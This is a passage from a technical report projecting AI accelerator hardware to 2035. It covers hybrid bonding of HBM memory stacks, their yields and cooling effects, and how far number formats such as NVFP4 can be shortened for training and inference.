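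HBM4 did not need denser connections either. Semiconductor Engineering gives its pad pitch as 10 micrometres, which seems too fine because SK hynix makes HBM4 with solder, and ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company's solder process can't go below 18 micrometres. A pitch wider than 10 micrometres would make alignment during hybrid bonding even easier.

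ServeTheHome also reports that HBM4 has over 20,000 vertical wires on a die of 141 square millimetres. At a pitch of 25 micrometres, which Vardaman says is possible with solder today, 20,000 joints would cover about 12.5 square millimetres, or 9% of the die. If the number of joints grows in proportion to the data pins, HBM5, with 4,096 pins, would need 18% of the die, and KAIST's HBM7, with 8,192, would need 36%. Some industry observers quoted by TrendForce expect the growing number of connections to revive the case for hybrid bonding. That seems more likely to happen with HBM7 in the mid-2030s than with HBM5.

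Denser dies also give buyers more capacity without more layers. Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie* reported in October 2026 that Samsung's 12-high HBM4E had passed NVIDIA's qualification tests. The stack holds 48 GB, the same as SK hynix's 16-high HBM4, because each die stores 4 GB instead of 3. A memory executive quoted by TrendForce in July said talks with customers about 16-high stacks were still limited and 12-high would remain the mainstream version of HBM4E.

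### Ways to keep using solder

Memory makers solder stacked dies in two ways. In thermocompression bonding, a machine heats each die and presses it into place. SK hynix instead stacks all the dies, melts the solder in one pass and fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens. This method, called MR-MUF, is faster, and Patel and colleagues say the compound also conducts heat better than the film Samsung and Micron use between dies.

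The equipment maker Hanmi is developing thermocompression machines for larger dies as an alternative to hybrid bonding. The machines can also bond without flux, the chemical that normally removes oxide from solder, and omitting it makes the stack thinner, according to Wccftech's *Work on Next-Gen HBM5 & HBM6 Memory Is Already Underway*. TrendForce reports that demand for these machines is growing as manufacturers make memory dies larger instead of adopting hybrid bonding.

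Semiconductor Engineering reports that some companies are exploring hybrid-bonding DRAM dies face to face in pairs, then soldering the pairs together. A 20-high stack would then have ten solder gaps instead of 20, and under the 775-micrometre limit its core dies could be 29 micrometres thick, just below the assumed minimum. If manufacturers could test each pair before soldering, a failed hybrid bond would waste two dies instead of the whole stack.

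### What the memory makers plan

SK hynix has validated a 12-high stack made with hybrid bonding, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Completes 12-High Hybrid Bonding HBM Validation* (2026). It has also ordered its first hybrid-bonding system for mass production, for about $15 million. But Lee Kang-wook, who heads package development at SK hynix, said in August that the method wouldn't be ready for HBM4E, which makes HBM5 the earliest possibility. He calls hybrid bonding essential from 20 layers, the same point at which the table above shows the change if the height limit stays at 775 micrometres.

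In 2025 Samsung planned to use hybrid bonding in HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to adopt hybrid bonding for HBM4 memory*, but it shipped HBM4 with solder. Samsung has since sent customers hybrid-bonded HBM4 samples and intends to use the method in some HBM4E products, 서 reported in *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'* in November 2026. Samsung expects to keep testing until 2027 whether the process suits mass production, and it has brought forward the opening of an advanced packaging plant in Onyang by a year.

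Samsung is also building a production line at Pyeongtaek with about 50 hybrid bonders, for both memory and logic. Installation should start around the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026). Of the two Korean outlets it cites, one expects full-scale production in 2029 and the other around 2030. At 1,600 dies an hour per machine, 50 machines could build 5,000 16-high stacks an hour, enough for about 5 million Rubin-sized packages a year if they did nothing else and had no failures. This is much more than a pilot line, so a shortage of machines is unlikely to explain the wait until 2029.

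Less is public about Micron. Vardaman reports that Micron prefers to place single dies rather than bond whole wafers, for the yield reasons given earlier. TrendForce reports that Besi already supplies Micron with hybrid bonders.

TechPowerUp's *HBM5 20hi Stack to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Technology, Potentially Transforming Business Models* reported a TrendForce forecast that all three companies would use hybrid bonding in 20-high HBM5. Chiang thinks cost and process control could delay it past that generation. The expected debut slipped two generations in 15 months, from HBM4 in Samsung's May 2025 plan to HBM5 in SK hynix's August 2026 statement, which is a good reason to treat the latest date as optimistic.

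### What is known about factory yields

No memory maker has published a factory yield for hybrid-bonded HBM. The current yield of about 10% mentioned earlier is an unnamed source's estimate, and the 60% break-even point is a general rule of thumb. SK hynix said in April 2026 that its yields had improved a lot in two years but gave no numbers.

Samsung's experience with solder shows that the 60% rule isn't strict. It started mass production of HBM4 with a yield below 60% and had reached 80% by August 2026 (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung crosses major milestone in flagship AI memory chip production*). High memory prices probably made the early losses bearable. The yield in *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Financial News, 2026) comes from reliability tests of HBM4E and isn't evidence about hybrid bonding.

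The better test is to compare the yield of a hybrid-bonded stack with that of the soldered product it would replace. With the same number of layers, a process with a 60% yield uses a third more DRAM per working stack than one with an 80% yield. Hybrid bonding therefore has to come close to solder's yield, or offer something solder can't, before buyers will pay for it.

### Why logic switched first

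Logic chips have used hybrid bonding in volume for years. AMD's 3D V-Cache places a die of extra on-chip memory on top of a processor, with pads originally about 9 micrometres apart. According to AMD figures reported by Vardaman, this gives more than 15 times the connection density of stacked microbumps and three times the energy efficiency. One version of AMD's MI300 accelerator bonds three processor dies and six accelerator dies on top of four input and output dies. The hottest dies are on top, where their heat can pass straight to the cooler.

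These products need far more connections than solder can provide, whereas HBM does not. They also have only one bonded layer, so yield losses don't compound as they do in a 16-high memory stack. Tall stacks can also fail in ways a single layer doesn't. Vardaman reports that some companies found voids in the lowest dies only after adding more dies on top, possibly because the warping of each layer adds up.

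The table shows how connections have become denser, with dates from Tom's Hardware. The last column gives the number of pads that fit in a square grid at each pitch.

| Company | Pitch (µm) | Date | Pads per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 9 | 2023 | 12,300 |
| TSMC | 6 | 2025 | 27,800 |
| TSMC | 4.5 | planned for 2029 | 49,400 |
| Intel, Clearwater Forest | 9 | first half of 2026 | 12,300 |
| Intel, next generation | 3 | no date given | 111,000 |

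Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor has compute dies bonded to larger base dies. Products lag behind the bonding pitches that factories offer. TSMC has offered a 6-micrometre pitch since 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's newest disclosed customer still uses 9 micrometres. A roadmap date for a finer pitch is therefore the earliest date a product could use it, and a forecast should add a year or more.

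NVIDIA's first major use of stacked logic will probably be Feynman, planned for 2028. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, 2026) expect it to resemble the stacking AMD has used since the MI300X. If so, the arithmetic units would sit on top of dies for input, output and perhaps cache, and the package would have only one layer of compute, as the earlier area estimates assume.

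Moving all the HBM-related circuits from a Rubin compute die to a lower die would also leave 19% more room for arithmetic without making the compute die larger.

A chip can have stacked logic without hybrid-bonded memory. TrendForce expects hybrid-bonded HBM to begin with Feynman, which it thinks will use HBM5 or custom HBM. But if Feynman arrives in 2028 and Samsung doesn't reach full-scale production of hybrid-bonded HBM until 2029 or 2030, the first Feynman packages will probably have soldered memory.

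### How much cooler a hybrid-bonded stack runs

Removing the gaps also removes material that conducts heat poorly. This lowers thermal resistance, the rise in temperature for each watt of heat. Samsung's 19% reduction for a stack tested alone is close to the 22.8% that SK hynix measured for an 8-high stack, according to Vardaman. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's reduction rose to 22.3% with twice as many copper pads and 29.1% with four times as many.

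Samsung also tested the stacks in a package with two GPU dies and eight memory stacks, similar to NVIDIA's Blackwell. In that package, hybrid bonding lowered the memory's total thermal resistance by only 7.7% with liquid cooling and 3.5% with air cooling.

The gain shrinks because heat leaving the stack must also pass through the thermal paste and cooler, and the adjacent GPU warms the memory. In this test, hybrid bonding reduced the stack's own thermal resistance by 12% to 13% rather than 19%, presumably because a packaged stack's resistance includes parts that bonding doesn't change. It also cut the heating from the GPU by about 10%, but the resistance of the paste and cooler rose by 2.3%.

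Samsung's percentages allow an estimate of each part's contribution. The calculation below uses Samsung's figure at normal base-die power, 13%, as the GPU's share of the resistance for both types of cooling.

| Part of the thermal resistance | Share with air | Share with liquid | Effect on total, air | Effect on total, liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the stack | 29% | 55% | −3.6% | −7.1% |
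| Heat from the GPU | 13% | 13% | −1.3% | −1.3% |
| Thermal paste and cooler | 58% | 32% | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | −3.5% | −7.7% |

The paste and cooler account for more than half of the thermal resistance with air cooling but only about a third with liquid cooling, so hybrid bonding helps more when the cooler is better. Even then, the gain in this package couldn't exceed about 13%, which is the improvement inside the stack.

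Samsung estimates that the lower thermal resistance would let operators use coolant 1 to 2 °C warmer or raise package power by about 4% at the same temperature, but neither gain is enough to justify a new process.

The cooling blocks planned for HBM5 might help more. SK hynix says its version, iHBM, lowers thermal resistance by over 30% and works with its existing solder process. That figure also covers only the memory, so the gain for a whole package would be smaller. Lee said the blocks can't be added to memory already in design, so they will arrive at about the same time as hybrid bonding and compete with it, though manufacturers could use both.

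### Early, central and late dates

The dates below are this report's estimates of when hybrid-bonded HBM will reach volume production. The capacities assume 4 GB per DRAM die, as in Samsung's HBM4E, to show the effect of bonding alone.

| Case | Volume production | Layers in 2035 | Stack height (µm) | Capacity per stack (GB) | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2028, in some HBM4E | 24 | 900 | 96 | 8.2 |
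| Central | 2030, with HBM5 | 20 | 775 | 80 | 8.2 |
| Late | 2033 or later, with HBM6 | 16 to 20 | 775 to 900 | 64 to 80 | 8.2 |

In the early case, Samsung's tests succeed, some customers buy 16-high hybrid-bonded HBM4E, and JEDEC raises the height limit. Reaching 24 layers with dies of at least 30 micrometres takes both hybrid bonding and the higher limit. The central case uses the later of the two dates reported for Samsung, which is also the end of the range that the research firm Counterpoint gives for SK hynix's HBM5, according to 서. In the late case, bond yields stay near 97%, and solder remains cheaper for any stack that fits. The late case looks more likely than the early one because the date has slipped often.

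The height limit affects capacity about as much as the bonding method does. A soldered stack under a 900-micrometre limit can have 20 layers, the same as a hybrid-bonded stack under a 775-micrometre limit. Rubin has 0.288 TB of memory. With the 24 stacks assumed for the central package in 2035, the total would be 2.3 TB in the early case, 1.9 TB in the central case and 1.5 to 1.9 TB in the late case. Denser DRAM dies would raise all three totals.

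Bandwidth per stack is the same in all three cases because hybrid bonding doesn't change the pins that leave the stack. Hybrid bonding did lower inductance by 35% and capacitance by 15% in SK hynix's 8-high test, so fast signals inside the stack should be easier to handle.

The date matters much more for memory stacked directly on the compute die. In the early case, such products could appear around 2032, after a few years of experience with ordinary HBM. In the central case they would be rare in 2035, and in the late case they would appear only after 2035. The higher bandwidth estimated earlier for a package with zHBM is therefore plausible by 2035 only in the early case.

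## Estimating how much further numbers can be shortened

Larger packages, faster memory and stacked dies all add hardware. Shorter numbers let the same hardware do more work, with some loss of model quality. This source of growth is limited because each stored number needs at least one bit, and chips already compute with four.

### Why fewer bits speed a chip up twice

A circuit multiplies two binary fractions much like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other and adding up the partial products. The circuit's size therefore grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length. BF16 stores seven fraction bits and has an implied leading 1, which makes eight, so each multiplication has 64 partial products. The version of FP8 with three stored fraction bits has 16, and FP4, which stores one, has four. The circuit only has to add the exponents, which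 takes little circuitry.

Shorter numbers also take less time to read from memory. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number rather than 4 because each block of 16 numbers also stores an 8-bit scale.

| Format | Partial products per multiplication | Rubin's peak speed (PF) | Bits stored per number | Numbers Rubin can read per second (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| FP8 | 16 | 17.5 | 8 | 19.2 |
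| NVFP4 | 4 | 35 | 4.5 | 34 |

Going from 16 to 8 bits makes Rubin's arithmetic 4.4 times as fast, while going from 8 to 4 only doubles the speed. On the GB300, the same steps gave factors of 2 and 3, so the speedup from each step partly depends on what the designers chose to build. On both chips, the total speedup was larger than the fourfold cut in number length.

Each further cut in precision saves less silicon because the rest of the multiplier shrinks more slowly than the partial-product array. *Jack Unit* (2025), a design for a multi-format arithmetic unit, puts the array at 73.3% of the area of a BF16 multiplier but only 53.8% of an FP8 one. If the array shrinks fourfold at each step, an FP8 multiplier is about a third the size of a BF16 one. If the other parts shrink by the same factor from FP8 to FP4 as they did from BF16 to FP8, an FP4 multiplier is about 40% the size of an FP8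 one. The array would then take up only a third of the FP4 multiplier, so even eliminating it would save no more than a third of the area.

The multiplier also needs circuits to line up the products and apply the scales, and an accumulator to keep a running total in a longer format. In *MIAO* (2026), cutting the total's fraction from seven bits to five saved 12.7% of the area and 13.9% of the energy of an array that multiplies 8-bit numbers, so a large part of the array's area and energy doesn't depend on how short the inputs are. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) models such arrays with one accumulator shared among many multipliers, which reduces the accumulator area and energy per multiplier.

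Chips that support many formats lose some of the theoretical gain from shorter numbers. *MFSA* (2026) describes a large multiplier block that splits into two, four or eight narrower ones, but the design aims only to double throughput each time the bit width halves. More elaborate 4-bit formats also need more chip area. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026) describes one whose arithmetic unit takes 66.6% more area than a plain NVFP4 unit, though the increase would be much smaller in a GPU that already handles several formats.

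Energy also falls faster than bit width. In the open-source arithmetic unit *FPnew* (2020), each halving of the format cut the energy per number by 58% to 66%. Moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) puts an FP32 operation at 1.31 picojoules and a 64-bit read from ordinary external memory at about 1,300 picojoules. HBM is much more efficient, but KAIST gives 4.7 picojoules per bit for HBM4, so reading one 8-bit weight still takes about 38 picojoules.

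Shortening weights from 4 bits to 1 would cut weight traffic by at most a factor of four, ignoring the scale factors. With a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, a 1-bit weight takes 1.25 bits, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4, so the reduction is at most a factor of 3.6.

### NVFP4 on a small block of numbers

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. NVFP4 scales ordinary numbers to fit this list. The weights 0.30, −0.11, 0.07 and 0.02 illustrate the method.

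1. Find the largest weight, ignoring signs, and choose a scale that turns it into 6. Here the scale is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05.
2. Divide every weight by the scale, which gives 6, −2.2, 1.4 and 0.4.
3. Round each result to the nearest FP4 value, which gives 6, −2, 1.5 and 0.5.
4. To use the weights, multiply by the scale again, which gives 0.30, −0.10, 0.075 and 0.025.

The errors are at most 0.01. But if the first weight were 3.0, the scale would be 0.5, and dividing the other three weights by it would give −0.22, 0.14 and 0.04, which all round to zero. Because one outlier can do this to the rest of its block, NVFP4 uses blocks of only 16 numbers, compared with 32 in the industry-standard MXFP4.

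The formats also differ in how precisely they store the scale. MXFP4 allows only powers of two, so the chip would round 0.05 up to 0.0625, and the weight of 0.30 would come back as 0.25. NVFP4 stores the scale as an 8-bit floating-point number, so the chip would round 0.05 to 0.0508, and the weight would come back as 0.305. Because these scales cover a narrower range than MXFP4's, NVFP4 first applies one FP32 scale to the whole grid of numbers.

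Even smaller blocks don't always help. Fasoli, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Is Finer Better?*, tested several language models with blocks ranging from 256 numbers down to 8. With 16-bit scales, smaller blocks always reduced the error. With NVFP4's 8-bit scales and no overall scale, one model got worse at blocks of 16 and two others at blocks of 8. Models with very small weights were affected most, because their scales fell where the 8-bit format is too coarse. Smaller blocks also need more storage. With 8-bit scales, the total is 5 bits per number at blocks of 8 and 6 bits at blocks of 4.

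Fasoli and colleagues at IBM propose using the scale's unused sign bit as a fifth exponent bit. Their version matched the accuracy of the existing scales without needing an overall scale. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin's Tensor Cores now accept such scales, so the industry has already adopted this improvement.

### Training at 4 bits

In the forward pass of a training step, the model computes intermediate results, called activations, and makes a prediction. In the backward pass, it computes gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the error, or loss.

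NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two training runs of a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, one mostly in 4-bit NVFP4 and one in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Test scores were mostly similar. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better on mathematics but worse on code, scoring 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA thinks may be noise.

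Three techniques made this possible. The first, stochastic rounding, rounds gradients up or down at random so that the result is right on average. A value of 1.4, for example, becomes 1.5 80% of the time and 1 otherwise. The second, a Hadamard transform, mixes the numbers in a block through sums and differences, which spreads an outlier over all of them. The transform cancels out when the chip multiplies two grids transformed in the same way. The third was to use the same rounded weights in the forward and backward passes. Removing any of the three made training worse.

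The run used 4-bit numbers for only part of its arithmetic. Linear layers do most of the matrix arithmetic, and NVIDIA kept 16% of them in BF16 because training diverged when all of them used FP4. Attention and several other operations also stayed at higher precision, and the final tests used BF16. The scores therefore show that 4-bit training can produce a good model, but they don't measure how well that model performs when run at 4 bits.

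*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several training recipes on two other models, training for up to 1 trillion tokens. One model has 8 billion weights. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, of which each token uses about 3 billion. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the best recipe. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, its final loss was less than 1.2% above that of a model trained entirely in BF16. The larger model's final loss was less than 0.81% above.

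The best recipe narrowed the gap by 0.24 percentage points on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger one. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.1%, so the improvement is real. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. This is a good reason to distrust claims about very low precision based on short runs.

Actual speed gains are smaller than the datasheets suggest. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-weight models on up to 160 billion tokens and timed the training recipes on the same accelerator.

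| Recipe | Thousand tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final loss relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18.8 | 1.0 | baseline |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's library | 27.6 | 1.5 | +1.34% |
| NVFP4, last four blocks of layers in BF16 | 27.1 | 1.4 | +0.87% |
| MXFP4 with custom code | 37.2 | 2.0 | +2.11% |

Blackwell chips nominally run 4-bit arithmetic four to six times as fast as BF16. Much of that gain disappears because the chip must also calculate scales, pack the numbers and rearrange them for each multiplication. Hu's custom code recovered some of the lost speed by combining these steps. Even with perfect software, if 15% of the work stays in BF16, a fourfold speedup in 4-bit arithmetic makes the whole job only 2.8 times as fast.

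### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits and fitted this formula:

L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, where N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are fitted constants, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. Rounding makes the model behave as if it had fewer weights. The factor in brackets appears three times because rounding reduces the capacity of the weights, the activations and the key-value cache independently. If each lost 10%, the effective number of weights would fall by 27%.

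Kumar and colleagues found that, if training cost is proportional to the number of bits, 7 to 8 bits gives the lowest loss for a budget of any size. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many weights to reach the same loss. The cost assumption fits Rubin's step from 8 to 4 bits but understates the gain from 16 to 8.

"Scaling Laws for Precision" also finds that when a model is trained in BF16 and its numbers are shortened afterwards, the damage grows with the number of training tokens per weight, probably because a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight. Past some point, extra training data makes the shortened model worse. Companies train small models on far more data than their size calls for, because small models are cheap to run. Llama 3 8B saw about 2,000 tokens per weight.

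Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats, and later work on floating-point formats gives a somewhat different answer. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that the best width is between 4 and 8 bits and rises with the compute budget. In *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for the difference, based on a much simpler model than a neural network. Integer rounding errors are the same size for large and small numbers, which shrinks the effective model. Floating-point errors grow with the number, which leaves the model's effective size unchanged. Both kinds of rounding add a fixed error and reduce the value of the training data.

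The fixed error matters because neither a bigger model nor more data removes it. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.25, but the rounded weight can only be 0 or 1. Training nudges the underlying, unrounded weight up whenever the rounded one is 0 and down whenever it is 1. The rounded weight then cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and its average loss stays higher than that of a weight fixed at 0.

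This example comes from Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, whose law adds the fixed errors of the forward and backward passes as separate terms:

L = (A × (ρ_N N)^(−α) + B × (ρ_D D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

Here ρ_N and ρ_D are the shares of the model and the data that remain effective after rounding, γ is a fitted exponent, not Kumar's sensitivity, and ε_f and ε_b are the fixed errors. Kim and colleagues fitted the law to 375 training runs, and it predicted the loss of larger models better than an earlier law that lacked the fixed errors.

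In a model of 430 million weights, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94% to 1.22%. Using it only in the backward pass raised the loss by just 0.32% to 0.72%, although that pass does two-thirds of the arithmetic. The backward pass is therefore the better place to use shorter numbers.

Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, reach a compatible result in theory. In their simulations with 1-bit fractions, rounding the forward pass harmed the final weights more than rounding the backward pass did. The reverse was true for weights averaged over the whole run, so which pass is more sensitive to rounding depends on how the developer produces the final model.

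Kim's law also predicts that larger training runs need more bits. As a run grows, other sources of loss shrink but the error from shorter numbers stays fixed, and eventually it outweighs the benefit of their speed. If NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and FP8 is 1.8 times as fast, FP8 becomes the best choice for both the forward and backward passes at about 5 × 10²² operations. Frontier training runs use 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, according to NVIDIA's report, so by this law they should all use FP8.

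That is a long extrapolation, because the largest run used to derive the law took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight run took roughly 7 × 10²³, which is past the point where the law predicts a switch to FP8. Its final loss was higher, as the law implies, but its test scores were mostly similar. Developers who care more about test scores than loss may accept 4 bits for longer than the law predicts.

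### More weights at fewer bits

Inference often has to fit in a fixed amount of memory, where shorter weights leave room for more of them. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three models, each with about 7.8 GB of weights. The models had 4 billion weights at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. They rounded the weights of the 4-bit and 1-bit models during training so that the models could adapt to the rounding.

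Their scaling law gives a weight stored in P bits a capacity of 1 − e^(−P/3.32). The table applies this law to the three models and counts the block scales in P. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval Instruct tests programming.

| Model | Capacity per weight | Effective weights (billions) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval Instruct | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
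| 4B, 16-bit | 99% | 4.0 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 26.2 | 89 |
| 12B, 4-bit | 72% | 8.7 | 50.9 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 79 |
| 31B, 1-bit | 31% | 9.7 | 51.6 | 45.3 | 42.7 | 61 |

The last bits of a weight add little capacity, so going from 16 bits to 4 more than doubles the model's effective size. Going from 4 bits to 1 adds only 12%. Scores also improve a lot in the first step, while the changes in the second are small and mixed.

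Saving memory this way requires more arithmetic. The 1-bit model performs 2.6 times as many multiplications per token as the 4-bit one, and the GPU still does them in BF16. In a test with a single user, 1-bit weights made one matrix multiplication 7.6 times as fast as 16-bit weights, compared with a theoretical 12.8 times. At a batch size of 256 there was no speedup. A chip with spare arithmetic capacity, such as Rubin when it generates text, can handle the extra multiplications, but a chip processing prompts can't.

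The training conditions also favoured the 1-bit model. All three models were trained on 150 billion tokens, which is about 37 per weight for the 4-billion-weight model and 5 for the 1-bit one. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does the least harm to lightly trained weights. A commercial model trained on hundreds of tokens per weight would probably lose more at 1 bit, but nobody has published a memory-matched test at that scale.

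Shortening a model's numbers can do damage that average scores don't show. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) took trained Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights and shortened the weights to 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. They measured accuracy and also reliability, which is how well a model's uncertainty about an answer predicts whether the answer is wrong. Accuracy rose with the total number of bits in the model. Reliability was highest for medium-sized models at 4 bits, and typing errors, slang and emoji in the question didn't hurt the 4-bit models more than the originals. Four bits is therefore a fairly safe choice for trained models, at least for answering factual questions.

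### Why the floors differ

The precision floor is the width below which the quality lost by shortening numbers further outweighs the speed gained. It differs between the kinds of number a model uses.

**Weights** can be the shortest. They don't change while the model runs, so a developer can spend days choosing scales and can train the model to tolerate rounding. The evidence above suggests a floor of 1 to 4 bits for stored weights. During training, however, NVIDIA's recipe also keeps an FP32 copy of every weight. In the worked example, FP4 values near zero were 0.025 apart, so an update of 0.001 to the weight of 0.02 would be lost if the chip stored only the rounded value.

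Activations change with every input, so the chip has to set their scales while it runs. They also contain outliers. Four bits works in most layers, but the last few need more, according to both NVIDIA studies.

**Gradients** tolerate 4 bits if the rounding is right on average. Otherwise, small errors in the same direction add up over many steps. Agrusa and colleagues found that correcting this bias mattered most for the gradients and gave no clear benefit for the other numbers in the backward pass. The totals accumulated across batches and GPUs stay in FP32.

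**Stored context**, the key-value cache, has the least evidence on how far its numbers can be shortened. Kumar and colleagues found that it responds to rounding much as activations do, but NVIDIA's training recipe keeps attention at BF16 or higher. The 1.3 GB cache in the earlier LLaMA 3 70B example also works out to 16 bits per number. A chip rereads the whole cache for every new token, so when texts are long, the cache's minimum precision matters more than that of the weights.

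### Rubin's lookup tables

NVIDIA's newest method shortens the stored weights but not the numbers used in the arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues explain that Rubin can store a 3-bit index in place of each weight. The index picks one of eight FP8 values from a table that 512 neighbouring weights share. The Tensor Core looks up the value and multiplies at FP8. Including the table, each weight takes 3.125 bits.

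A developer can place the eight values where a group's weights are densest, whereas NVFP4 has fixed steps. But NVFP4 sets a separate scale for every 16 weights, while one table has to suit 512. The table could therefore be more or less accurate than NVFP4, depending on the model and on how developers fit the tables. Ibarra and colleagues give no accuracy measurements.

With the tables, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would shrink from 1,575 GB in NVFP4 to 1,094 GB and fit in four Rubin packages instead of six. In the earlier example with 100 billion weights and one user, the time to read all the weights would fall from 5.2 milliseconds at FP8 to 2.9 in NVFP4 and 2.0 with the tables. But peak arithmetic would fall from 35 PF to 17.5 PF, because the multiplications run at FP8. The tables would therefore speed up text generation but slow down the processing of long prompts, unless something other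 than arithmetic already limits the chip.

### Does the floor move?

The evidence suggests that the minimum useful bit width varies. It rises with the amount of training data per weight. According to Kim and colleagues, it also rises with the training budget, but the law of Kumar and colleagues predicts no such effect when developers can choose the model size freely. A fixed memory budget lowers the minimum, because shorter numbers leave room for more weights. Better methods lower it too. Improved recipes have cut the loss gap of 4-bit training, and block scales explain part of why Maskey and colleagues got good results at widths that earlier studies had ruled out.

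Numbers can be shortened less in arithmetic than in storage. Four-bit training still needs some layers at higher precision after a year of improvements, and the multiplier can shrink little further below 4 bits. Epoch AI's view that little room remains to shorten numbers is therefore about right for arithmetic but too pessimistic for weights in memory. The gap in precision between storage and arithmetic will probably widen, with short weights in storage and longer numbers in the arithmetic units, as in Rubin's tables.

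### Remaining gains by 2035

The estimates below are this report's own and are relative to a chip of the same size that uses FP8 for everything. The memory column assumes that weights and cache account for equal shares of the traffic when both are stored in 8 bits. This is roughly true of the earlier example of one Rubin GPU serving 140 short texts, if the cache is stored in 8 bits instead of 16.

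| Case | Gain in arithmetic | Bits per weight | Bits per cached number | Gain in memory traffic | Gain if only weights count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0× | 4.5 | 8 | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| Central | 1.7× | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.1× | 2.6× |
| High | 2.8× | 1.25 | 3.1 | 3.7× | 6.4× |

In the low case, the largest training runs stay at FP8, as Kim's law predicts. Operators still store weights in NVFP4 for inference, but storing the cache in shorter numbers does too much harm. In the central case, 85% of the arithmetic runs in 4 bits at twice the speed of FP8, and the rest stays at FP8. Weights use lookup tables like Rubin's, and the cache moves to NVFP4.

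The high case needs weights near 1 bit to work in heavily trained models. It also needs arithmetic that runs 85% of the work at four times the FP8 speed. Multiplying by a 1-bit weight can only change a number's sign, so the multiplier would be tiny, but designers would have to make the accumulators much smaller as well.

Rubin can already deliver the central-case gain in arithmetic speed, because its 35 PF at 4 bits is twice its FP8 speed. Forecasts that start from the 4-bit figure should use no further gain in the central case and a factor of about 1.6 in the high case. Forecasts that start from TPP should use no gain in the low and central cases, since TPP cancels the gain from shorter numbers.

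Links between packages may benefit less, because NVIDIA's 4-bit training recipe still uses BF16 for the partial results that GPUs add together in tensor parallelism. In the earlier example of a prompt batch on 72 GPUs, 4-bit arithmetic would cut computing time from 4.4 milliseconds to 2.2, but sending the 16-bit numbers would still take 8.3 milliseconds.

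## Combining the limits into a projection to 2035

The projection scales Rubin's arithmetic speed with package area and its memory bandwidth with the number of stacks and pins. Shorter number formats let a chip do more operations per second and move more numbers over the same bandwidth. The projection also needs estimates of how much more arithmetic each square millimetre of silicon will do and how much energy each operation will take.

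### Density and energy per operation

Rubin's compute dies hold about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, and progress in density has slowed. The writer Veedrac argued in 2021 that hardware had plenty of room left, and graded that forecast in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. TSMC's 3-nanometre generation made the densest chips only about 35% denser. The second version of that generation has SRAM cells no smaller than those in the 5-nanometre generation, and TSMC and Intel promise slightly under 20% more SRAM per unit of area from their next generations. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which transistor gate spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

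The low density estimate of 1.3× assumes this shrinkage happens in only one direction. The central estimate of 1.8× is about what three steps like TSMC's A14 would give. The high estimate of 3× means growth of 13% a year, below the 20% a year between 2016 and 2025.

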